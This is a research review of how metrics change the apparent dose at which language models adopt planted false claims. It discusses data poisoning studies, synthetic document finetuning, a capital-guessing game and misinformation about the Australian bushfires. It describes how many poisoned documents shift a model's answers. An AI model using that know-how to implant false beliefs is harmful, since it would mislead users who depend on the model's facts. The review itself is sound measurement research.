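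A low ceiling instead raises the threshold. Suppose the model completes the three-step inference without an unrelated mistake only 80% of the time. The score is then $0.8p^3$ and reaches 50% at about 390 documents instead of 281. A weak model that is bad at arithmetic could therefore seem harder to mislead than it is.

The cut-off can matter as much as the metric. On the plain preference test, the model follows the claim 10% of the time at 19 documents and 90% of the time at 540. From the same data, a researcher looking for the first signs of adoption and one looking for reliable adoption would report thresholds that differ by a factor of nearly 30.

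Testing only a few widely spaced doses can exaggerate or hide differences between thresholds. Suppose researchers train on 30, 300 and 3,000 documents and report the lowest dose at which each measure passes 50%. If the inference measure passes at 300 and the recitation measure at 3,000, the reported thresholds differ by a factor of ten, even though the true ratio is about 1.5. With doses of 50, 500 and 5,000, both reported thresholds would be 500.

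The number of test questions sets a similar limit. At 100 documents the model recites the string 3.1% of the time, so an experiment with 20 independent questions has a 53% chance of recording no recitations. The researcher might then conclude that recitation begins above 100 documents, when the test was too small to detect it.

### Do metrics create sudden jumps?

Researchers have debated a similar problem with model size in place of dose. Some skills, called "emergent abilities", seem absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. If the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, the chance of getting all $L$ tokens right is roughly that chance to the power $L$, which stays near zero over a wide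 range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent and don't have equal error rates.

They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger. But when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models had been scoring above chance.

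Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of them occurred under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. They also produced a jump deliberately. They trained image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

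This is strong evidence that a jump under such a metric doesn't establish a jump in the model, but weaker evidence that the underlying change is always smooth. The arithmetic test covered only the four model sizes then available to the public, too few to rule out a jump between two of them. The paper itself says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

The two metrics also distort the curve by different amounts. In the worked example, the preference score rises from 10% to 90% over a 29-fold increase in dose. The five-token recitation does so over a 13-fold increase, so exact match makes the rise steeper but still gradual. A multiple-choice grade on a single question jumps from 0 to 1 at 100 documents. Averaging over many questions smooths this jump if their grades jump at different doses.

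Other researchers have since found abrupt changes that continuous metrics don't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and three other benchmarks, all three models stayed at or near guessing level until their average training loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and a Chinese exam, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, and found that improvement began at the same loss.

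They also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which did improve before the tipping point. But it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had apparently learned to spread probability more evenly across the options without learning the answers.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, where a flat stretch turns into a gradual climb. This is compatible with much of the earlier argument, since a smooth climb can still look like a jump under exact match. But it counts against assuming that a continuous metric will show steady progress from the start. A preference margin could also stay flat for the first few hundred documents before rising. The straight line in the worked example would then be wrong, and small doses wouldn't predict the effect of larger ones.

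In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found another kind of discontinuity by training many copies of the same model with different random seeds. One of their experiments is close to a dose series. They took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 copies for each mixture.

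When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. Above 20%, all copies scored around the guessing level of 25% or higher. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. The two groups were still there when the researchers measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak ($p < 0.001$). The distribution of the copies' ordinary training loss had only one peak.

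The scoring rule therefore doesn't cause the split, although the split mostly concerns whether the model learned an answer format. The grammar experiment is a better parallel to a planted claim, because two rules were rival explanations of the same training examples. When 10% of the sentences favoured the correct rule for forming English questions, some copies of the model scored 0% and others 80–100%. Even when all the sentences favoured it, some copies learned the wrong rule.

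In another task, adding long numbers, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the proportion of successful copies mostly rose gradually. This matters for dose studies that train one model per dose. Suppose the chance that a training run adopts the claim is 30% at 100 documents and 70% at 300. With one run at each dose, a researcher has a 49% chance of seeing a jump from failure to success, a 42% chance of seeing the same result at both doses, and a 9% chance of seeing success at the lower dose and failure at the higher one. The jump would be real for those two models but would be weak evidence of where the next pair would change.

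A smooth average can also hide a change in part of the model's behaviour. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report no visible break in the loss curve of a model trained on Shakespeare, but a distinct transition in its use of real words. This is thin evidence because it comes from one model with only 3.6 million parameters.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. For a planted claim, a reported jump should therefore count as a jump in the model only if it appears on a continuous metric, with closely spaced doses and across several seeds.

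### The case of "Layer of Truth"

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) report both an answer rate and a continuous margin for models trained on false facts, and claim that the models' beliefs flip abruptly. In the February 2026 version, they continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training text covered 52 facts, each with a true answer and a plausible false one, such as the cheetah and the tiger for the fastest animal. It imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news, forums and academic writing.

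They measure dose by the poison ratio, the share of this text that gives the false answer, and tested ratios of 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. The rest of the text gives the true answers, so a higher ratio means both more false text and less true text. Even the lowest ratio is a substantial dose in absolute terms. A run had about 12,000 steps of up to 1,024 tokens, so 10% is up to about 1.2 million tokens of false text, or about 24,000 per fact.

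The researchers sorted the models' answers into correct, false and ambiguous, using ambiguous for anything that matched neither the true nor the false answer. For the 3B model, they also compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, by subtracting the logit of the false answer's first token from that of the true answer's first token. At the last layer, this difference is a preference margin for the first token. A negative margin favours the false answer, the reverse of the sign in the worked example.

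| Poison ratio | False answers, all model sizes | Mean logit difference in the last layer, 3B model, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

In the 50% row, the 3B model already favours the false answer on average, yet under a third of its answers are false. If the margin were 1.5 in favour of the false answer on every question, the formula in the worked example would give 82%.

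The main reason is probably that the difference varies widely between questions, so a minority of strongly shifted questions can pull the mean below zero. Churina and colleagues report standard deviations of about 3 to 6. If the difference were −9 on 30% of the questions and +1.7 on the other 70%, the mean would be −1.5 and the standard deviation 4.9, but the model would favour the false answer on only 30% of the questions. The paper doesn't give the median for this ratio, which would help to check this explanation. If the differences instead followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the model would favour the false answer on about 62% of the questions, and the low answer rate would need another explanation.

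Ambiguous answers are a plausible reason for the gap between the false-answer rate and the first-token margin. They make up 25–35% of answers at most ratios, and they lower the false-answer rate even if the model leans towards the falsehood. The answers also come from prompts in ten formats, some of which the models handled badly from the start. Before training on any false text, one model answered "hockey stick" to a multiple-choice question that didn't offer it, and replied to a request for structured output with "The answer is 42". The first-token margin isn't affected by what the model writes next, so the two metrics can differ even on the same question.

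The ambiguous answers also limit how high the false-answer rate can go. At 100% poison, the mean difference of −7.3 would correspond to a false-answer rate of 99.9% if every question had that difference and the model always gave one of the two answers. But the highest rate at any ratio was about 64%, in the 7B model.

The data therefore contain at least three thresholds, estimated here by linear interpolation between the tested ratios. The mean difference crosses zero at a poison ratio of roughly 40%. The false-answer rate reaches about 30%, half its ceiling of about 60%, at a ratio of 50%, and it reaches 50% at a ratio of roughly 80%. Four tested ratios are too few to make these estimates precise, but they are enough to show that the threshold could be twice as high under one definition as under another.

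According to the paper's abstract, poisoning at 50–100% flips over 55% of responses from correct to false, but the results section gives 27–33% for the 50% condition and reaches 55% only at 90% and above. A reader relying on the abstract would put the threshold for a majority of false answers at 50% poison or lower, while the figures in the results section imply a threshold between 50% and 90%. The results section is the better guide, because the appendix also describes the 50% condition as partial corruption.

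#### Are the flips abrupt?

Churina and colleagues describe long plateaus of stable preference, followed by rapid transitions to the false answer. They infer that falsehoods stay latent until exposure reaches a critical level. Their main evidence is the share of questions on which the model prefers the false answer at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

This metric depends only on the sign of the margin. If the margin on one question moves from +0.2 to −0.2, the question flips from correct to false, even though the probability of the false answer rises only from 45% to 55%. The researchers checked that their general trends held when they allowed small tolerances around zero, so the flips probably aren't all this marginal, but the metric is still discontinuous with a tolerance.

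The continuous figures show no plateau followed by a jump. At 100% poison, the mean difference in the last layer was +0.51 at step 100, −4.78 at step 1,161 and −7.3 at step 11,610, so most of the change came early. At 50% poison, the mean went from about −0.6 at step 5,825 to −1.5 at step 11,650, which looks more like a slow drift than a flip.

However, three checkpoints can't rule out an abrupt change between steps 100 and 1,161. Averaging over questions can also hide one, because 52 sudden flips at different steps would average to a smooth curve. Measuring the margin for each question at closely spaced checkpoints would settle this. The researchers saved extra checkpoints around the first flips, so they may be able to do it. Until then, their results show that many preferences changed and that the change could be quick, but not that there is a critical dose.

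Checkpoints are also an imperfect substitute for doses, because a model a tenth of the way through a run differs from one that has finished training on a tenth of the text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose during the first 200 steps and later declined, so equal amounts of text had unequal effects.

The dose at which the shift appears is also uncertain. The paper reports a visible shift under full poisoning after about 1,000 steps, which it equates to about 100,000 tokens. But its appendix gives 1,024 tokens per step, which would make 1,000 steps about a million tokens. Some falsehoods appeared much sooner. By step 100, a 3B model trained at 50% poison named the Lusitania as the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank in 1912 and gave a fluent account of its voyage.

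In the paper's examples, models trained for 300 steps or fewer often justified the false answer coherently, while models trained for more than 1,000 steps kept the false answer but tended to repeat themselves or drift into chatter. A metric based on coherent explanations could therefore rise above its threshold and later fall below it, even though the direct answer stayed false throughout.

Some of that decline may not be caused by the falsehoods. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the poisoned 3B models scored on average 12 to 16 percentage points below the original model. A control 3B model, trained on the same schedule without false statements, lost about 15 to 17 points by the later checkpoints. The paper attributes the poisoned models' loss to the false data, but at this model size, training on such narrow text seems to account for the loss whether the text is true or false.

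## When a model repeats a false claim but seldom uses it

Comparing recall in one study with use in another reveals little, because the models, claims and training text usually differ too. Tian and Rizoiu avoided this problem by giving the same trained models both the direct test of capitals and the guessing game, *Guess the Capital*.

### How the capital game works

The game has two players. The Archivist is the trained language model, and the Investigator is a simple program that has to find a country's capital among eight city cards. For France, the cards show Paris, the planted capital Berlin and six other capitals, in random order. The Investigator has no geographic information, so it depends entirely on the Archivist's answers.

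Each card has a code of seven binary digits, one for each question. The first question lists the four cities whose codes begin with 1 and asks whether the capital of France is among them. The other six questions do the same for the other digits. The Archivist answers from memory, without seeing the full set of cards, and its training text contained no examples of the game.

Tian and Rizoiu read each answer from the model's probabilities. For a group of cities $S$, let $\ell(S)$ be the log probability that the model continues the question with "true" minus the log probability that it continues with "false". They ask about the four listed cities, $S_j$, and separately about the four remaining ones, $S_j^c$, and combine the results:

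$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{1}{2}[\ell(S_j) - \ell(S_j^c)]}}$$

The answer is yes if $p_j$ is at least 0.5. A bias towards "true" on every question raises both terms by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The method also rules out invalid answers.

The Investigator then picks the card whose code differs from the seven answers in the fewest places. Any two codes differ in exactly four places, so four of the questions separate Paris from Berlin and the other three put them in the same group. A model that consistently treated Berlin as the capital would reproduce Berlin's code, and the Investigator would pick Berlin in every game, even if one of the seven answers didn't match the code.

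If the model's answers fit Berlin on two of the separating questions and Paris on the other two, then Paris, Berlin and one of the other six cities all fit equally well. The Investigator then chooses among the three by how confident the answers were, so it can pick the third city even though the model is divided between Paris and Berlin.

Each false-trained model, $P$, plays the same games as its matched truthful control, $A$, with 25 sets of cards per country. For the two smallest models, a second truthful model, $B$, has a different random seed. Let $T(X,Y)$ be the share of games in which $X$'s answers lead to the true capital and $Y$'s to the false one. The excess after false training is

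$$E = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(A,B) + T(B,A)\right]$$

The subtracted term is the rate at which two truthful models disagree in this way. After 1,000 false statements per country, the excess was 8.9 percentage points in the smallest model and 3.1 in the next smallest. It was positive in every run at both doses tested, 500 and 1,000.

### Results after 1,000 false statements

In the direct test, the model scores the true and false capitals as endings for five sentence openings per country. The test counts a false choice when the false capital has the higher average log probability per token. The table compares this test with the game.

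| Model | False choices, direct test | False choices in game, truthful control | False choices in game, false-trained | Increase (points) | Games won by truthful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 14.4 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.0 | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 3.1 | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 4.4 | 84.7% |
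| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.7 | 95.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 10.3 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.8 | 84.2% |

On the direct test, all eight models appear thoroughly misled, but false training raised their false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. The direct test also ranks the models incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher than Gemma on it, but false training raised Gemma's false choices in the game six times as much.

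Tian and Rizoiu describe these figures as averages over five seeds, but in their appendix they attribute the same averages for the two smallest models to three runs, so it is unclear how many independent runs those rows average.

Counting only false choices also understates the damage. Gemma's win rate fell by 26.4 points, far more than its rate of false choices rose, because many of its answers now led to one of the other six cities. Some of these errors probably come from answers that mix the true and false capitals, but a general decline in Gemma's ability to answer such questions would also produce them.

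### How much of the gap comes from the tests themselves?

The game's error correction hides weak effects. Suppose the model gets the three shared questions right and follows Berlin on each separating question independently with probability $s$. If ties go equally often to each of the three cities, the Investigator picks Berlin with probability

$$P(\text{Berlin}) = s^4 + 4s^3(1-s) + 2s^2(1-s)^2$$

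A model that follows Berlin on 10% of the separating questions would produce Berlin in 2% of games, and one that follows it on 20% would do so in 8%. The probability reaches 50% when $s$ is about 54%, and 96% when $s = 90\%$. The game therefore understates weak effects and overstates strong ones.

Tian and Rizoiu checked this by looking at the answers before the Investigator combined them. On a single separating question, the smallest false-trained model answered in line with the false capital in 42.4% of games, against 26.9–28.6% for the two truthful models. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 21.2% and 14.2–14.4%. The difference for the 1.5B model was about 7 points on a single question but 4 points in the full game, so error correction hid nearly half of the effect in this model. But it can't explain most of the gap, since 21.2% is still far below the 100% on the direct test.

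The saved games were also replayed with fewer questions. With only three questions, the codes of two cards may differ in just one place, so the Investigator can't correct any errors. False training still increased the number of false choices.

Adding more cities as options explains little of the drop in the smallest model's score. The model preferred the false capital every time when the only alternative was the true one, and 94.5% of the time when all eight cities were options. Its score fell to 42.4% when it had to judge whether the capital was in a group of four, and to 21.3% in the full game.

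That last drop is about as large as we would expect from the individual answers. The smallest model got 54.7% of the separating questions and 76.2% of the shared ones right. If the seven answers were independent, these accuracies would produce the false capital in about 22% of games. We don't need to assume that the model also has trouble making decisions. The main thing to explain is why it answers the group questions so differently from the direct ones.

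Inability to play the game can't explain why Qwen3.5-9B seldom used the false claim. It won 99.4% of games after truthful training but chose the false capital in only 2.7% after false training. Inability is a serious concern for the smallest model, which won only 56.5% of games even after truthful training, when guessing would have won 12.5%. That model probably couldn't pick the false capital every time even if it had fully adopted the claim, so its score needs rescaling before anyone compares it with the direct test.

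The direct test also exaggerates the difference, because it records only which capital scores higher, not by how much. In a separate set of runs with the same training recipe, Tian and Rizoiu also measured the strength of the preference on a scale where 0.5 means the two capitals score equally. After 1,000 false statements per country, the average was 0.613 for the smallest model and 0.570 for the 1.5B model. The 100% scores in the table therefore probably reflect fairly narrow leads, which a change of prompt could easily reverse.

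Some of the false choices in the game may also be ordinary mistakes. A player who missed the true capital and guessed at random among the other seven cards would pick the false one 14% of the time. In the two smallest models, the false capital made up 14–19% of wrong choices after truthful training and 33–37% after false training, so their errors shifted towards the planted claim. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made up about a quarter of wrong choices after either kind of training, so that model's increase of 1.7 points may only mean that it made more mistakes of every kind.

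True statements in the training text might also have kept the false claims from affecting the game. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu trained one more model at each of the two smallest sizes without the true statements. The excess switches from the true to the false capital were 4.2 and 1.5 points, compared with 8.9 and 3.1 points in the runs that kept them. The decrease itself means little with only one run per size, but the result is evidence against the idea that competing true statements cause the gap.

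### How the gap changes with dose

The strength of preference had already shifted at the lowest dose. In the smallest model it was 0.174 after 100 false statements per country, while the truthful controls stayed between 0.049 and 0.091 at all doses. The true capital was still well ahead on average.

Written answers can stay the same while these probabilities rise. In another run, Tian and Rizoiu divided 999 false statements among the target countries. The probability of the false answer's first token was 12.79% in the smallest model, compared with 0.66% after truthful training, and 13.53% in the 1.5B model, compared with 0.005%. Neither model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts. A researcher who read only the answers would conclude that this dose had no effect.

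Increasing the false statements per country from 500 to 1,000 raised the rate of false choices on the direct test from 54.5% to 100% in both models. The effect on the game grew much less, from 11.6 to 14.4 points in the smallest model and from 3.0 to 4.0 points in the 1.5B model. If adoption means making the false choice at least half the time, both models adopt the claim at a dose below 500 on the direct test, but neither adopts it in the game at any tested dose.

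The effect on the game is much smaller than the effect on the direct test, but it appears at least as early. By 500 statements, the smallest model showed four-fifths of the game effect it had at 1,000, while false choices on the direct test had reached only a little over half of their final level.

At the dose of 500, direct choices may have split almost evenly because 465 true statements remained in the training text, nearly as many as the false ones. In runs whose text contained no true statements about the target countries, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma chose the false capital on every direct question after only 128 false statements per country. These models are larger and were trained with a different recipe, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the direct threshold depends on the ratio of false to true statements and not just on the number of false ones.

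At higher doses, the direct test stops being informative. All three models in the next table scored between 98.3% and 100% on it at every dose, but the effect on the game kept growing.

| Model | Increase in false game choices, 128 statements | 1,000 statements | 4,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 points | 1.7 points | 4.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.0 points | 10.3 points | 17.2 points |
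| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 5.3 points |

The first column is weak evidence for Llama and Gemma because each figure comes from a single run with its own training recipe. Llama's 0.3 points is the difference between three false choices and two in 300 games. The last figure for Qwen3.5-9B is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points between runs. All six models tested at both 1,000 and 4,000 statements showed a larger effect at the higher dose, which is more convincing than any single figure.

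These are very large doses. In the two smallest models, false statements made up about 21% of the training tokens at 500 statements per country and 35% at 1,000. Ordinary web text is unlikely to contain so much about eleven false capitals. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the metrics diverge than of how strongly false text on the web would affect a model.

### More documents and more varied documents

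Slocum and colleagues used text that was much more varied than the capital statements, which used five templates. They also tested separately how the amount of text and its variety affect the scores.

In the runs with 500 to 40,000 documents, adoption typically began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, scores on open questions and two-option multiple choice were already high for the more plausible claims, such as subtle technical falsehoods and false versions of past events. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 documents still raised scores for blatantly false claims and on Context Comparison, in which the model chooses between full accounts of both worlds.

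A researcher who asked only direct questions about a plausible claim might therefore stop at 10,000 documents and miss a further effect. But Context Comparison doesn't measure use, since it shows the model the claim. The experiment shows that a harder test of the claim requires a larger dose, but not whether tasks that depend on the claim do too.

The runs with more documents also trained for more steps. With one pass over the data and eight documents per training step, 40,000 documents take 5,000 steps, while 500 take about 60. The runs with a fixed number of steps separate the two effects. For plausible claims, 20 passes over 2,000 documents worked about as well as a single pass over 40,000, even though a single pass over 2,000 was usually too little. Repetition can therefore replace new documents for these claims, and a threshold of "2,000 to 10,000 documents" partly reflects the amount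 of training.

The amount of training needed also depends on how much of the model it can change. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that modify their effect. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. With matrices of rank 1 instead of the usual 64, one pass over 40,000 documents was much less effective, but ten passes produced strong adoption. Whether a set of documents reaches the threshold can therefore depend on the rank.

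More varied documents helped wider reasoning much more than direct answers. Slocum and colleagues explain this by saying that variety forces the model to connect the claim with more of what it already knows. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the experiment measured only the scores and not these connections.

With only one prompt for generating documents, the training text consisted of paraphrases of the description of the false world, with no news articles or textbooks. The first increase in variety therefore also changed the type of text. Slocum and colleagues found elsewhere that documents work better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens, so part of the improvement could come from the type of text.

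Narrow repetition had a similar limit with AlphaEdit, a model editing method that changes weights directly. Each description was split into single-sentence claims, which were then edited into the models. The edited models largely failed to apply the claims in related tasks, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. This is weaker evidence about training data, because editing works differently from training on text.

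A small technical choice can affect some metrics more than others. In the standard recipe, the model sees the marker in front of each document but doesn't learn to predict it. When Slocum and colleagues used the same documents but trained the model to predict the marker too, scores fell most clearly on Context Comparison and on questions about the claim's consequences.

For plausible claims, direct answers depend mainly on how much false text the model trains on, and repeating text can largely substitute for adding new text. Whether the model uses a claim beyond direct answers depends heavily on how varied the text is. Training on text from five templates may therefore be one reason false capitals had so little effect on the game. Running the game on models trained with varied documents would test this.

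### Why a model may not use what it can repeat

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the gap. The simplest is that training stores the claim in a form that only some prompts retrieve.

Tian and Rizoiu found that results differed even among direct questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 128 false statements for each of 12 countries. The model completed a sentence with the false capital for all 12 countries and gave the false city for 11 when asked to name the capital. When asked to write a factual sentence, it described all 12 capitals correctly. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, giving 11 false answers when asked for a sentence and at most 6 when asked for just the city. There was only one run per model, so these results are weak evidence about the model families. They do show that measured recall depends on the prompt, so there is no single recall score to compare with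 use.

The marker in SDF is meant to create this kind of dependence, by teaching the model to bring up the claim mainly after the marker. If the marker works too well, the model may not retrieve the claim during a task. Apollo Research dropped the marker after its models ignored planted claims during tasks, which fits this explanation. But Slocum and colleagues found that the marker and the added web pages made little difference to how deeply their models adopted the claims, so the marker may cause the problem only in some recipes.

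A model may also fail to chain two facts. If it has learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin, and it knows that Berlin uses the euro, it could conclude that Chile's capital uses the euro. Two benchmarks for edited models, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), include questions of this kind, whose answers depend on an edited fact that the question doesn't state.

Tian and Rizoiu tested chaining by asking false-trained models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. One prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked the model to name the capital first. Across three false-trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 63 of 231 answers matched the false city when the models named the capital first, but only one did when they gave the answer alone. The truthful controls never gave such an answer in either format.

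This is good evidence that writing down the false capital makes a model more likely to draw its consequences. It is weaker evidence that the models can't connect the facts without writing them down, because a model can recall that Chile uses the peso without thinking of a capital. The prompts also differed in wording and in how long an answer they allowed. Only four questions, all for the same trained copy, met stricter rules. These required, among other things, that the false-trained model could state the false capital and that the original model knew the false city's currency or continent. All four questions showed the pattern.

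The strict rules matter because a model can fail a chained question simply by not knowing one of the facts. In another test, with five other kinds of relation, Tian and Rizoiu found no successful chains in 180 attempts in any condition, including truthful training. None of the trained models had learned both of the facts needed, so the test couldn't show whether they could have combined them.

The model may score low in the capital game because it fails to chain facts. To judge whether France's capital is among four listed cities, it has to retrieve a city and compare it with the list without writing the city down. If this is the reason, letting the model name the capital before each answer should lead to more false choices.

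Another mechanism is the reversal curse (Berglund et al., 2024), in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model trained on "The capital of France is Berlin" learns to answer "Berlin" when asked for France's capital, but it may still answer "Germany" when asked which country's capital is Berlin. Allen-Zhu and Li have studied related failures, in which a model has stored knowledge but can't manipulate it.

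In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the 1.5B model learned to repeat false capitals but seldom used them in other kinds of questions. They trained it on 800 false statements per country, with all the true ones removed, and computed the loss only on the words of the answer. The model then gave the false capital on all 55 direct prompts, including 11 that stated the true capital. But it gave the correct country for 10 of 11 questions asked in reverse, chose the true capital in 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions, and rejected all 11 false statements when asked to judge them. Measured adoption of the false claims would therefore be complete with direct questions and zero with true-or-false questions.

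This training was unusually narrow, so the contrast may be sharper than in a typical run. Reversal probably explains little of the gap in the capital game, because the game's questions start from the country, as the training sentences do.

Forgetting can also widen the gap. Chang and colleagues reported in 2024 that facts added during pretraining fade as training continues. A small loss lowers scores more on tasks with several steps. If the chance of following the claim at each step falls from 95% to 90%, the score on an inference with three independent steps falls from 86% to 73%.

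Models don't always fail in these ways. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can infer facts that are only implicit across many separate training documents. The SDF models of Slocum and colleagues also used planted claims in reasoning that took several steps. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the model with the planted Fibonacci claim cited the invented research on traders as a reason for the programmes' growth.

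In that task the model could write out the claim before drawing a conclusion from it, while the capital game measures only a single word of output. Models in SDF studies may therefore make stronger use of claims partly because the tasks give them room to write, and not only because the training text is more varied.

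## When a false claim affects inferences without being recited

A recall metric can also underestimate a false claim's influence, showing little or no effect at a dose that has already changed a model's summaries or decisions. Tian and Rizoiu found examples of this in the capital game and in an experiment with real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires.

### Arson arrests without the planted number

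In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the 256,000 training tokens. For comparison, they trained models with corrected posts or neutral text in the same positions, using three seeds for each kind of text. They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B throughout the appendix. The appendix is probably right, since it documents the training settings for these runs.

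They then asked each model 12 questions about the fires, such as a request for a news brief. None of the questions contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson. Two annotators, who didn't know which text a model had trained on, labelled the answers and agreed on both measures below.

| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
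| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

On wrong numbers, the false posts look no worse than the corrected ones. On arson arrests, they had five times the effect.

Searching for the planted number, 183, would also miss eight of the 15 answers that included arson arrests, because those eight gave the number as 13, 18 or 133. The search could flag harmless answers too, because all the models had read true passages saying that 183 people faced legal action.

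It is debatable whether this effect goes beyond recall. The posts stated that police had arrested arsonists, so a news brief that says the same repeats part of the planted claim, and a direct question about arrests might have detected it. It is safer to conclude that a recall metric for one part of a claim can miss another part. The wording of the question also matters. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, the false-trained models didn't mention arson arrests in any of 12 answers.

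The three false-trained models gave 12 answers each and asserted arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of them, while no control model did so more than once. The difference is clear for such a small experiment, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment covers only one family of claims.

The evidence about dose is also limited. In a single run with 25 false passages, the model asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with 100. The threshold could be below 25 passages, or this run could be unusual. Tian and Rizoiu say that this run doesn't establish a dose response.

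### Separating the number from the wording

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages to find out which part of the posts caused the false accounts. Each passage paired one of two numbers, 24 or 183, with one of two descriptions, charges over allegedly deliberate fires or arrests for arson. They trained three models on each of the four combinations and three on neutral text, then asked each model four new questions.

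| Number in training passages | Description in training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral text) | None | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The arrest wording produced arrest claims with either number, and the false number produced answers of 183 with either wording. A researcher who checked only for the false number would find nothing wrong in the third row, although more than half the answers there contained the false story.

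The same models also answered the 12 questions from the earlier experiment. Models trained on the arrest wording made arrest claims in 14 of 36 answers when the number was 24 and in 16 of 36 when it was 183, while models trained on the other texts made none. Changing the questions had a much larger effect on how often the number appeared. It appeared in 4 of 36 answers for each group trained on 183, down from 5 of 12. A threshold for recalling the number would therefore depend heavily on which questions the researcher used.

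The false wording also displaced the true one. Models trained on the charges wording described people as charged over deliberately lit fires in at least half their answers to the four new questions, but models trained on the arrest wording never did. One model trained on the arrest wording gave the correct number, 24, but said these people had been "arrested for arson".

Fully correct accounts were rare even after truthful training. Only 1 of 12 answers from the models trained on the true details ("24" and "charges") gave the right number, legal description and scope, and made clear that the charges were unproven. A study that counted every incomplete account as a sign of misinformation would therefore find misinformation in models that had never seen any.

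### Wrong decisions after the number has faded

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether decisions recover once a model stops giving the planted number. About a quarter of the way through training and again at the end, they asked the models from the Facebook experiment how many people the police had charged over deliberately lit fires. The true number is 24. They then used a fixed rule to check whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100.

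On the recall metric, the false-trained models' replies giving the planted number, 183, fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. Fifteen of the original 22 had changed to 133, which still exceeds both cut-offs. Wrong decisions rose slightly, from 78 to 86 out of 96.

The rise isn't good evidence that the false posts did more harm as training went on. Wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, often because those models gave 133 as well. The excess over neutral training therefore fell from 23 decisions to 18. Replies of 183 declined much more, so the effect on decisions lasted longer than the repetition of the exact number.

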